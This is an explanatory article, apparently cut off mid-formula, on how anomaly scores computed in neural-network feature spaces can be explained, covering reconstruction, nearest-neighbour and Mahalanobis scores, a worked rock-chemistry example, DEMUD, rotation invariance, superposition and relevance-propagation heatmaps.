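# Explaining anomaly and novelty scores computed in a learned feature space

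## What an anomaly score measures and what it means to explain one

Anomaly detection means finding observations that do not fit the rest of a dataset. Banks use it to catch fraudulent card payments, factories use it to spot scratched or incomplete parts, and planetary scientists use it to find a few unusual rocks among thousands of observations of Mars. Examples of anomalies are scarce, and a new anomaly may not resemble earlier ones, so most detectors learn from normal data alone. Such a detector builds a model of normal data and gives each new input an anomaly score, which measures how far the input departs from that model. Users who need a yes-or-no alarm set a threshold on the score.

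Older detectors mostly worked on named measurements, such as a sum of money or a percentage of iron. Photographs and text don't come as named measurements, so many current detectors pass the input through a trained neural network, the encoder, which turns it into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. That vector is the input's embedding, the space of all such vectors is the feature space, and the score is a distance in that space. The approach works well. *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) fitted a model to a single normal picture per product category and reached an AUROC of 97.1% on a standard set of industrial photographs. (AUROC is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input; guessing gives 50%.) But a factory inspector who receives an alarm from such a detector gets only the score, or at best the score and a location, and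 usually wants to know why the input was flagged.

### Anomalies, novelties and out-of-distribution inputs

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that departs considerably from some concept of normality. If normal data follow a distribution with density $p^+$, the anomalies are the points $x$ where $p^+(x) \le \tau$ for some small threshold $\tau$. An anomaly score, such as the negative logarithm of the density, gives rarer inputs higher numbers. In practice $p^+$ is unknown, so the detector uses an estimate based on examples, and every score is relative to those examples.

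Some authors separate anomalies from outliers and novelties, and Ruff and colleagues illustrate the difference with cats. If cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare cat breed, is an outlier. A newly created breed is a novelty because the range of normal cats has grown. People may want to study the anomaly, throw out the outlier and update the model for the novelty. The methods for finding them are much the same, so Ruff and colleagues use one word for all three. Explanations do depend, however, on whether a detector compares each input with a fixed stock of normal data or with whatever it has processed so far. In the second case, the output is a novelty score, and the reason for it changes as the detector processes more items.

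The term "out-of-distribution" comes from work on classifiers. A network that can only sort pictures into cats and dogs will put an airplane into one of those two classes, and out-of-distribution detection tries to flag the airplane before that happens. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe the task as finding inputs from a different distribution than the training data. They add that an anomaly can come from the same distribution, as with the LaPerm, a rare breed of cat. In practice, according to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), anomaly detectors typically train on normal samples without labels, while out-of-distribution detection involves labelled categories.

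*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained jointly on pictures and text have blurred these boundaries. With such a model, "out of distribution" means outside the list of class names that a user supplies, regardless of what was in the training data. An explanation of a score therefore has to state what the input was compared with. A picture can be unlike any of the listed classes but similar to something seen before, or the reverse.

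### Three common scores

Write $x$ for the vector to be scored and $\mu$ for the mean of the normal vectors.

**Reconstruction error** starts from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which normal data vary most. Put the top $k$ of these directions into the columns of a matrix $U$. The closest vector to $x$ that the model can produce is

$$\hat{x} = \mu + UU^{\mathsf T}(x-\mu).$$

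The difference $r = x - \hat{x}$ is the residual, and the score is its length, $R(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2$. Variation along the known directions does not affect the score, however large it is, while all other variation counts in full. Lendering and colleagues use the square of this length as the score. They represent each small patch of a picture as a vector of 1,536 numbers and keep enough directions to cover 99% of the normal variance. *One Subspace Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a variant with several sets of directions, in which a patch scores high only if none of the sets can reproduce it.

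**Distance to the nearest normal vector** needs no model of variation. The detector stores normal vectors in a memory bank $M$ and computes

$$s(x) = \min_{m \in M} d(x, m).$$

The distance $d$ may be the straight-line distance. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) instead uses one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which depends only on their directions.

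**Mahalanobis distance** assumes that normal vectors follow a Gaussian, the bell curve in many dimensions, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The score is

$$s(x) = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

which is, strictly, the squared distance. The inverse covariance makes a departure count for more in directions where normal data hardly vary. When the normal data fall into classes, the usual version fits one mean per class and a shared covariance, and takes the smallest distance to any of the means.

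### A worked example

In an invented example, a geologist measures the iron, silica and water in a batch of rocks, in percent by weight. The average rock is (10, 50, 2). The model contains only one direction of variation, (0.6, 0.8, 0), along which iron and silica rise and fall together. A new rock has the values (13, 54, 7).

Subtracting the mean leaves (3, 4, 5). Its component along the known direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 5 = 5, so its projection onto that direction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0). Adding the mean to this projection gives the model's reconstruction.

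| | New rock | Average rock | Reconstruction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 13 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| Silica | 54 | 50 | 54 | 0 |
| Water | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The residual is (0, 0, 5) and the score is 5. The reading (the claim in ordinary words about what made the score high) is "more water than expected". All three quantities are above average, but iron and silica are exactly as high as the known pattern predicts.

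The other two scores lead to slightly different explanations of the same rock. If the memory bank contains a rock at (13, 54, 2), the nearest-neighbour distance is also 5, and the difference is again entirely in water. If the bank contains only (10, 50, 2) and (16, 58, 2), the new rock is about 7.1 from both, and its iron looks too high compared with the first but too low compared with the second. An explanation based on a nearest neighbour therefore depends partly on which normal examples are in the bank.

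For the Mahalanobis distance, suppose normal rocks have a standard deviation of 5 along the iron-and-silica direction and of 1 in every direction at right angles to it. The score is then 5²/5² + 5²/1² = 26. Water contributes 25 of this, and iron and silica contribute the remaining 1, though they add nothing to the reconstruction error.

The result is easy to read because each coordinate has a name and a unit, and the whole residual falls on one of them. But the size of the residual depends on the unit. Recording water in tenths of a percent would turn the residual of 5 into 50 without any change in the rock. Ruff and colleagues warn that features with wide value ranges can dominate distance computations, and such features can dominate a reading in the same way.

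### DEMUD: residuals that scientists can read

*Guiding Scientific Discovery with Explanations using DEMUD* (Wagstaff, Lanza and colleagues, 2013) presents a working detector based on the arithmetic of the rock example. DEMUD, short for Discovery through Eigenbasis Modeling of Uninteresting Data, was intended for scientists with far more data than they could look through. It first ranks all items by reconstruction error under a model of the full data set. It selects the item with the largest error and outputs the residual for every feature as the explanation. It then moves that item to a set of "uninteresting" items, meaning those the user has already seen, and refits the mean and the principal directions to that set. The next selection uses the error under the refitted model, which measures how novel an item is relative to those already seen.

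A small test on glass fragments shows the effect of refitting. The first fragment selected was container glass with 5.4 percentage points more potassium than its reconstruction. The second was window glass with 6.1 points less, because it was now being compared with the potassium-rich container glass. Both readings are correct, but "less potassium than expected" is informative only to someone who knows which fragment was selected first.

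The more demanding test used data from CRISM, an instrument on a Mars orbiter that records how much light the surface reflects at each wavelength. Wagstaff and colleagues divided a scene of the Nili Fossae region into 26,500 segments, each with 230 features covering near-infrared wavelengths from 1.1 to 2.6 micrometres. Only 18 segments contained magnesite, a carbonate mineral that forms in the presence of water. Using three principal components, DEMUD selected one of them on its fifth selection, while random selection needed 1,472 selections.

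The residuals were large at 2.3 and 2.5 micrometres, where absorption is diagnostic of magnesite, so a geologist could identify the mineral from the residuals. The residual was very small at 1.9 micrometres, where the spectrum also has an absorption band, because that band occurs throughout the scene and the four earlier selections had already added it to the model.

The residuals were also large between 1.5 and 1.8 micrometres, where they reflected the segment's overall brightness, which carries no information about composition. These residuals contributed to the score, and it took an expert to know that they were of no mineralogical interest. The comparison method, a principal component model of the full data set that never updates, selected its first magnesite segment thirteenth. It used the same 230 named features, but it left small residuals at every band, so there was no salient reason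 in its residuals for the selection. Named features make it possible to interpret the residuals, but the model of normality must also leave the unusual part of the segment in them.

Wagstaff and colleagues also tested whether the residuals helped a person classify spectra. They used laboratory spectra from the calibration materials of ChemCam, a laser instrument on the Curiosity rover, and labelled the largest residuals with chemical elements where these were known. For a sample of rhodochrosite, a manganese carbonate, the labels showed more manganese than expected and less iron and magnesium. A scientist from the instrument team sorted DEMUD's first 20 selections into eight rock and mineral types, first without these explanations and then with them. The scientist's accuracy rose from 25% to 50%, compared with 13% for guessing. Only one expert took part and saw the same 20 spectra twice,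 so some of the gain may come from practice. Wagstaff and colleagues also concede that the labels are somewhat cryptic to non-geochemists.

### Faithful and intelligible explanations

An explanation must make sense to a human user and accurately reflect the model (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022, *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*). It is faithful if it names what actually produced the score. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that making sense is harder to define because it depends on human cognition, which is unpredictable. They therefore set a minimum standard, under which an explanation is intelligible if it is possible to assess, for any input, whether the stated property applies. "Contains a zebra" meets this standard. An inspector or a geologist needs somewhat more, an explanation that people can both understand and use correctly.

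The invented rock shows how an explanation can be intelligible without being faithful. "It has too much iron" is easy to understand and check, and the rock's iron is above average, but iron contributed nothing to the reconstruction error. If the geologist lowers the iron from 13 to the average of 10 and scores the rock again, the score rises from 5 to about 5.5, because so little iron no longer fits with so much silica. Lowering the water to 2 brings the score to zero. This is a rescoring test, which changes the property given in a reading and checks whether the score moves as that reading implies.

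When the features come from a neural network, an explanation can be faithful to the score but useless to the person inspecting the result. In *Interpretable Discovery in Large Image Data Sets*, Wagstaff and Lee (2018) applied DEMUD to photographs encoded by a network, and one version of the explanation was a list of 4,096 residuals. The list is perfectly faithful because the score is the Euclidean norm of those residuals, but Wagstaff and Lee describe it as not directly interpretable.

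An explanation of an anomaly score can be short and faithful but still useless. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined a strong image classifier whose Mahalanobis scores detected unfamiliar images poorly. The scores rose with the length of the feature vector, whether or not the input belonged to the training distribution. The detector tended to miss plain black or single-colour images, which often produce small activations. For many inputs to this detector, "the vector was long" would largely explain a high score but tell an inspector almost nothing about the picture. Scaling all vectors to the same length before fitting the Gaussian improved detection consistently across 44 models.

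An explanation of an anomaly score is faithful if it identifies what produced the score, even if that isn't the object's actual defect. If a detector raises an alarm on a broken part because of a shadow beside it, the faithful explanation is the shadow. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) calls its explanations largely faithful because they agree with the true type of anomaly in 73.8% of cases, but this agreement measures whether they are correct about the object. A better argument, which the paper makes elsewhere, is that its explanations reuse the scores that drive the detection.

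An object can differ from the training data in ways that a person would notice but that barely affect its anomaly score. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used Mahalanobis distance on its features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a strict yes-or-no standard for faithfulness may be unrealistic, and they call for a graded one. Dasgupta and colleagues offer a possible measure, sufficiency, which is the share of inputs with the stated property that get the same decision. If "water above 5%" explains one alarm, and nine in ten rocks with that much water also set off the alarm, the sufficiency is 0.9. Sufficiency depends on which rocks the detector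 receives, so it has to be measured again at each new site.

### Explaining one decision and explaining the detector

A reading such as "more water than expected" explains one decision, while an explanation of the whole detector describes what it would do with any input. Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate the difference with decision trees. A person can read all of a small tree and understand every prediction it makes. A large tree may be too big to understand as a whole, but the path to a particular prediction can still be short enough to follow.

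An explanation of the whole rock detector would be "iron and silica rise together in a ratio of three to four, water stays at 2%, and any departure from this raises the score". The geologist can learn from it that a rock with high silica and low iron would also cause an alarm, which nobody could learn from the reading of the wet rock. But it doesn't show which departure occurred in the rock on the table. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) holds that explanations of single decisions generally suit anomalies better, because they are specific to the individual observation. That seems right for an inspector dealing with one alarm, but someone deciding whether to install the detector needs an explanation of the whole. With DEMUD, such an explanation would also go out of date quickly, since the model changes after every selection.

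Claims that a detector is "interpretable" often don't distinguish between understanding how it computes scores and understanding why a particular part scored high. Lendering and colleagues call their method interpretable, and the word fits in the first sense. The fitted model is only a mean vector and a set of directions, usually less than a megabyte, and the scoring rule takes two lines to write down, so a reader can follow every step of the computation. Detectors of this type score a picture patch by patch and average the highest 1% of patch scores, which in the setup of *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) means 14 patches out of 1,369. An inspector can find out which patches caused an alarm, but the information about what was wrong with them is in residuals with hundreds of coordinates each, and none of those coordinates has a name like "water".

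## Why the numbers in an embedding cannot be read one by one

"More water than expected" was a good explanation of the rock's score because every coordinate had a name, the squared score was a sum over the coordinates, and one coordinate accounted for the whole sum.

The coordinates of an embedding usually have no names, because training does not assign them meanings. Researchers look for meanings afterwards, often by finding or generating the images that give a coordinate its highest values. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) did this for the last layers of an image classifier. In the output layer, each coordinate stood for a class such as "restaurant" or "ostrich". In the two hidden layers below it, coordinates tended to respond to several different concepts. The images generated for one of them kept showing a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, so a large residual on that coordinate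 would be hard to describe in a few words.

A coordinate-by-coordinate explanation also gets very long. If a residual of 4,096 numbers, like those Wagstaff and Lee obtained from photographs, points in a random direction, its largest coordinate accounts for about 0.4% of the squared score, and it takes roughly 500 coordinates to account for half. Real residuals are not random and may be concentrated in fewer coordinates, but even if the largest coordinate's share were ten times higher, 96% of the squared score would remain unexplained.

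The score can still be split over coordinates, because the squared residuals add up to the squared score. But the same score can be split in infinitely many other ways, and it gives no reason to prefer any one of them.

### The rotation argument

A rotation turns all the vectors in a space together without stretching anything. In matrix form it is a square matrix $Q$ with $Q^{\mathsf T}Q = I$, which preserves every length and every angle. The case against reading coordinates runs as follows:

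1. If someone rotates all the vectors, normal and new, and fits the detector again, every input keeps its score.
2. The rotated vectors hold the same information as the originals, and any later part of the network can work with them equally well.
3. The rotation changes the coordinates, and therefore changes any reading that goes through them one by one.
4. So neither the score nor the network's behaviour gives a reason to prefer one list of coordinates over another.

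The claim about scores follows from the formulas. For the distance to the nearest normal vector, $\lVert Qx - Qm \rVert = \lVert Q(x-m) \rVert = \lVert x-m \rVert$. The cosine version also stays the same, because rotations preserve angles. For reconstruction error, the rotated normal data have mean $Q\mu$ and principal directions $QU$, so the new reconstruction is

$$Q\mu + QU(QU)^{\mathsf T}(Qx - Q\mu) = Q\bigl(\mu + UU^{\mathsf T}(x-\mu)\bigr) = Q\hat{x}.$$

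The new residual is $Qr$, which has the same length as $r$.

Mahalanobis distance survives even more. Let $A$ be any invertible matrix, including one that stretches some directions and skews others. The covariance of the transformed data is $A\Sigma A^{\mathsf T}$, and

$$(Ax-A\mu)^{\mathsf T}(A\Sigma A^{\mathsf T})^{-1}(Ax-A\mu) = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

This is why recording water in tenths of a percent multiplies the rock's reconstruction residual by ten but does not change its Mahalanobis distance, provided that the geologist re-estimates the covariance. When normal examples are few, engineers often add a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix to make it invertible. After that, only rotations leave the score unchanged.

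This argument does not apply to detectors that depend on the axes, such as those that divide each coordinate by its own standard deviation or those built from decision trees that split on one coordinate at a time.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains how the rest of a network can compensate for a change of coordinates in word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. If all the vectors are multiplied by an invertible matrix $M$, and the weights applied to them are multiplied by $M^{-1}$, the result is an identical model with completely different coordinates.

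### The rotated rock

In the rock example, we can keep the iron axis and rotate the silica and water axes by 45 degrees. One new axis, A, then measures silica plus water, and the other, B, measures water minus silica, with both values divided by √2 to preserve lengths.

| | New rock | Average rock | Reconstruction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 13 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| Axis A | 43.13 | 36.77 | 39.60 | 3.54 |
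| Axis B | −33.23 | −33.94 | −36.77 | 3.54 |

The residual is now (0, 3.54, 3.54), with signs that depend on which way the axes point, and its length is still 5. "Water" is no longer on the list. A coordinate-by-coordinate reading would attribute half of the squared score to A and half to B, and a geologist who didn't know how those axes were built could not use it.

The residual vector as a whole still has a meaning, because in either set of axes it runs from the rock the model expected to the rock on the table. If the geologist has a few wet rocks and a few dry ones that are otherwise alike, she can average the vectors of each group and subtract. The difference points along (0, 0.71, 0.71), which is the water direction in the new axes, and projecting the residual onto it gives 5 again. Elhage and colleagues describe the same method for word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "woman"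 from the vector for "man" gives a gender direction. The method needs labelled examples, though, and if the wet rocks also happen to contain more silica, the direction will be slightly wrong.

A short list of coordinates doesn't prove that the axes are good ones. For any single residual, the axes can be rotated so that one of them points along it, which puts the residual's entire length on that axis. The explanation then lists only one coordinate but is uninformative. It would be stronger evidence for the axes if many different anomalies each produced residuals on only a few of them, since no rotation can guarantee that for all the anomalies at once.

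### Preferred axes in trained networks

However, training might settle on axes that mean something, because many network layers apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, and the result depends on the axes. The most common such function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees to (0, −1.41), the ReLU turns it into (0, 0), and rotating back cannot restore the 1.

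Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. They find one in the neurons of convolutional networks, an older design for processing images, and in some layers of transformers, the design behind current language models. Word embeddings lack one, and so does a transformer's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. (This is unrelated to the residual of an anomaly score.) The objection is therefore weak for detectors that take their vectors from a residual stream. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with the axes but doesn't guarantee that they will.

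The objection also leaves the claim about scores intact, because a Euclidean distance treats all axes alike, however the encoder produced the vector. Preferred axes could supply names for individual coordinates, but those names would come from outside the score, and whether the axes do supply them has to be tested empirically.

In an early study, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) concluded that individual coordinates were no better than random directions for inspecting a network. Using a network for handwritten digits and AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, they collected the pictures that gave the highest value on a single coordinate, and then those that gave the highest value along a random direction. Both kinds of collection looked coherent. For example, one coordinate picked out digits with a round lower stroke, and one random direction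 picked out digits with a loop at the lower left.

However, they judged the pictures by eye, and people readily find a theme in a row of ten pictures. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result for language, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent patterns about as often for random directions as for trained neurons. This may mean that random directions are meaningful, or equally that coherent top examples are weak evidence of meaning for any direction.

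In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how well individual units match human concepts instead of judging the match by eye. They used pictures in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they marked the regions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5% and compared these with the labelled regions for each concept. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 4% of the area the two regions covered together. When they rotated the layer at random, its units detected 80% fewer distinct concepts, although a network that undoes the rotation classifies pictures exactly as well as before. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the full rotation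 on two more AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and interpretability fell significantly in both.

This better experiment shows that some trained layers do have preferred axes, but an anomaly explanation needs much more. The 4% overlap threshold is low. Human raters agreed on an interpretation for only 194 of the 256 units, and they accepted 71% of the automatic labels for those units. The labels also describe what a unit responds to at the top of its range. A residual may come from a moderate rise or from a value that is lower than expected, and the test did not check whether "lamp" is the right word for either. Even if every unit had a name, the residual would have just as many entries to read.

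### More features than dimensions

There may be no rotation that makes each number in the embedding correspond to one feature. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's snout, that the network represents as a direction. Elhage and colleagues propose that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, so if it holds five features, some of their directions must overlap.

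"Toy Models of Superposition" describes small networks trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Overlap causes little error when features are rare, because two of them seldom occur together and a ReLU can filter out the small errors that remain.

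Even someone who knows all five directions in the pentagon can misread a residual. Suppose that one feature alone produces a residual of length 5. Projecting it onto the directions of the two neighbouring features, 72 degrees away, gives about 1.5 each. Projecting it onto the other two, 144 degrees away, gives about −4.0 each. These projections suggest much more of the first feature, slightly more of two others and much less of the remaining two, but only the first feature has changed. In a space of several thousand dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller because enormous numbers of directions can be almost at right angles to each other, but many more features contribute small errors.

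A coordinate can respond to several features without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that lie on perpendicular axes and are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each coordinate now responds to both features, but the features' directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back loses nothing. They also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which several features ended up on one neuron through chance at the start of training, although the network had enough dimensions to give each feature its own. Mixing caused by rotation can be undone by finding the right axes, while superposition requires more directions than there are coordinates.

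Nobody knows how much each of these causes contributes in real networks. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalises from their toy models, and Shi and colleagues report that the relative contributions in a trained model have not been measured.

### Can the right directions be identified from the data?

Like the score and the coordinates, unlabelled data alone do not reveal the right directions. Researchers call a representation disentangled when each underlying factor of variation, such as the position or colour of an object, changes its own part of the vector. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can find such a representation from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

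The proof starts from factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$ that vary independently. It constructs a function $f$ such that changing any one factor changes every coordinate of $f(z)$, yet $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$. The simplest case is two independent factors that follow the same bell curve. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud that looks the same when turned by 45 degrees. A method that uses only the resulting pictures cannot determine whether $z$ or $f(z)$ generated them, and a representation that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other. The theorem also allows $f$ to bend the space and covers distributions that change when rotated.

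The result concerns arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) allows that the structure of real data may favour the right solution in practice. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets whose true factors they knew. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some models were well disentangled, but there seemed to be no way to identify them without the true labels, which someone explaining an anomaly detector generally doesn't have.

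In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish statistical identifiability, which means getting the same representation from every training run, from structural identifiability, which means getting one that matches the true factors. They prove that under certain conditions the vectors in an intermediate layer are nearly the same in every run, up to a rigid transformation (in effect, a rotation). The main condition is that the later layers neither stretch nor compress distances much, which they admit is difficult to check.

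If that holds, two engineers who train the same encoder separately should get similar distances, and so similar anomaly scores, but different coordinates, as in the rotation argument. The measurements support this only roughly. For two separately trained copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, matching the coordinates one to one left an average error of 0.382, measured as a fraction of the width of the space. The best rotation (with rescaling) reduced the error to 0.206, a clear improvement but still large.

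Nelson and colleagues then tried to remove the leftover rotation with independent component analysis (ICA). ICA first whitens the data, rescaling them until they vary equally in all directions, and then searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible. It cannot work on bell-curve data, because every rotation of the whitened data looks the same, but real features rarely have this distribution. Without comparing the two networks directly, ICA achieved between 25% and 59% of the best rotation's improvement, depending on the model.

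An experiment on microscope pictures of cells suggests that the axes recovered by ICA carry meaning. Researchers trained a classifier built from decision trees, which is sensitive to the choice of axes, to detect whether a particular gene had been switched off. For the gene MTOR, the AUROC was 0.690 with whitened vectors, 0.705 after ICA and 0.679 after a random rotation. A Mahalanobis score fitted to the same data would be identical in all three cases. The differences are modest, but ICA also scored higher than the random rotation for five other genes.

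ICA also made simple autoencoders, networks that compress an input and rebuild it, much better at separating known factors in artificial pictures. Their average score rose from 0.39 to 0.65, on a scale where 1 means that each coordinate encodes a single factor. However, Nelson and colleagues used the true factors to choose the best models for that comparison, and Locatello and colleagues found such help indispensable. Even when an axis appears in every training run, a person still has to examine it before it can be named.

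ICA also returns at most one direction per dimension, so it can't separate five features in a plane. When there are more features than dimensions, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders, which learn a much larger set of directions. Shi and colleagues review the theory and find that these are guaranteed to recover the true directions only under specific assumptions about how the activations arise. An autoencoder that rebuilds the vectors accurately may still have learned the wrong directions.

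### Information that is mixed and information that is gone

If no single coordinate represents a property, the property may be spread over many coordinates, like the water in the rotated rock, or the encoder may have discarded it. These two cases call for different remedies.

Information mixed across the numbers in an embedding is often easy to recover once someone knows what to look for. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note that a single linear map can read a word's part of speech from a language model's vectors, although individual neurons respond to many concepts at once. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple model trained on labelled examples to predict a property from the vector. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains information about that property.

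If a linear readout fails to find a property, the property may still be there. Shi and colleagues show this with one number that stores two features as the value of the first minus the value of the second. A positive number means the first feature and a negative number the second, so a ReLU can read both almost perfectly when they are rare. But the best linear readout never explains more than half of the variance of either feature.

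We can't tell much about what an encoder's vectors contain from its accuracy at its original task. Sevetlidis (2026) gives a short proof in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*. If a classifier computes a vector $h(x)$ and then a label, we can append another quantity $q(x)$ to the vector, such as the brightness of the picture, and have the final step ignore it. Every label stays the same, but the vector now also contains the brightness.

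A Euclidean anomaly score includes the extra number, because its squared difference contributes to the distance. The detector can then flag a picture for its brightness, even though brightness has never affected a classification. So an explanation of what the classifier relies on may be wrong about the detector, even when both use the same encoder.

Information that the network discards cannot affect the score, because two inputs with the same vector get the same score under any scoring rule. An explanation that attributes a high score to a discarded property is therefore unfaithful, even if the property is obvious in the picture. The network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks is close to this case, since its features barely separated dogs from cats. No choice of directions in the feature space can recover discarded information. A decoder may still add the missing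 detail to a reconstructed picture, but that detail comes from the decoder.

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, argue that detectors regularly miss anomalies for this reason. In one of their examples, rockets are normal and airplanes are anomalies, but the encoder places the two close together, so airplanes get low anomaly scores. They call what sets an airplane apart a novel feature, meaning one that the encoder has not learned to represent.

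Their remedy is to check how much of the input the encoder used. They use a type of network whose entire computation for a given picture can be written as a single linear map, which shows what the encoder responded to. They then measure the angle between that map and the picture. A large angle means the encoder left much of the picture unused, and they add this measurement to the usual distance score. They report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies on difficult benchmarks.

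The gain depends heavily on the kind of anomaly. On industrial photographs, Sivaprasad and Fritz's method reached an AUROC of 89.3%, compared with 87.9% for the strongest earlier method designed for whole objects. But PatchCore, which compares small patches with a memory bank, reached 99.1% without their addition. They explain that when features are local, a scratch almost always displaces something familiar. How much an encoder discards therefore depends on the layer and on the size of the region that each vector describes.

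Superposition can also lose information. It relies on certain combinations of features being rare, but a rare combination is often what makes something an anomaly. Suppose that a single number is positive for rust and negative for a dent. This works well as long as the two rarely occur together. A part with equal amounts of both gets a zero, the same as a part with neither, so no decoder can tell them apart and the detector gives the damaged part the same score as an undamaged one.

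In practice, encoders more often weaken a property than erase it. An engineer who can change one property of an input on its own can check what happened to it by repeating the rescoring test and comparing the vectors as well as the scores. If the vector doesn't change, the encoder discarded the property. If the vector changes but the score doesn't, the encoder kept the property and the model of normality treats that variation as normal, as it did when iron and silica varied together in the rock example. If both change, the property affects the score, and it makes sense to look for its direction.

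The test has to change the property itself, because a property the encoder discarded can still correlate with one it kept. Suppose an encoder ignores colour but registers rough surfaces. Rusty parts will get high scores, and their colour will seem to explain why. But if someone paints a smooth part the colour of rust, its score will stay low. An inspector who cares about discoloration needs a different encoder, because colour does not affect this one's scores.

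## Explanations drawn on the input: heatmaps and normal counterparts

The coordinates of an embedding have no names, so the most common explanations of anomaly scores for photographs use the original picture. A heatmap colours each region of the picture by how much it contributed to the score. A normal counterpart is a real or generated normal example that an inspector can compare with the flagged picture. With either method, a person still has to look at the picture and identify what is wrong, such as a scratch on a part.

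### From the score back to the pixels

*Towards Explaining Anomalies* (Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon, 2018) argues that normal and anomalous inputs need different explanations. An input is normal if it resembles any one of the stored normal examples, so it makes sense to show which one. An anomaly differs from all of them, so it makes more sense to show which parts of the input account for the difference.

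*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) describes several common detectors using the same three steps. Each detector extracts features from the input, measures their distance to one or more templates of normality, and pools the distances into a single score.

| Detector | Features | Templates | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimator | Pixels | All normal training pictures | Soft minimum |
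| Autoencoder | Pixels | The network's own reconstruction of the picture | None |
| Deep one-class network | Learned features | One fixed centre | None |

The soft minimum is close to the smallest distance, but if several distances are nearly tied, it takes all of them into account.

Once a detector is in this form, layer-wise relevance propagation can trace its score back to the input. The method starts with the whole score and divides it among the inputs to the last step. It then divides each share among the inputs to the step before, and continues down to the pixels. For the pooling step, write $h_j$ for the squared distance to template $j$ and $s$ for the score. Template $j$ receives

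$$R_j = \frac{e^{-\gamma h_j}}{\sum_l e^{-\gamma h_l}}\,s,$$

where $\gamma$ controls how strongly the soft minimum favours the nearest template. The distance step then splits each template's share over the coordinates, in proportion to their squared differences:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i-u_{ji})^2}{h_j}\,R_j.$$

Here $a_i$ is a coordinate of the input's feature vector and $u_{ji}$ is the same coordinate of template $j$.

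For example, a memory bank might contain only (10, 50, 2) and (16, 58, 2). The wet rock, (13, 54, 7), is at a squared distance of 50 from both, so each stored rock receives half of the score.

| | Difference from first rock | Difference from second rock | Relevance | Slope of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | +3 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Silica | +4 | −4 | 16 | 0 |
| Water | +5 | +5 | 25 | 10 |

The last column shows how fast the score rises when a value rises slightly. A simpler method, sensitivity analysis, uses the squares of these slopes as the explanation. For this rock it would give iron and silica no importance, because the rock lies halfway between the stored rocks and a small step away from one is a small step towards the other. But if the geologist changes the iron and silica to the values of the first stored rock, the squared distance to the nearest rock falls from 50 to 25, a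 drop equal to their combined relevance of 9 + 16. Kauffmann and colleagues describe this weakness in their 2018 paper and add that the slope of a plain distance stays the same however far away the input is, so it cannot reflect how anomalous the input is.

Squaring removes the signs, so the geologist can't tell from a relevance of 9 for iron whether the rock has too much iron or too little.

If the detector compares learned features, the shares still have to pass through the layers of the encoder. Suppose that a layer computes its outputs from values $b_p$ with weights $w_{pi}$. The basic rule is

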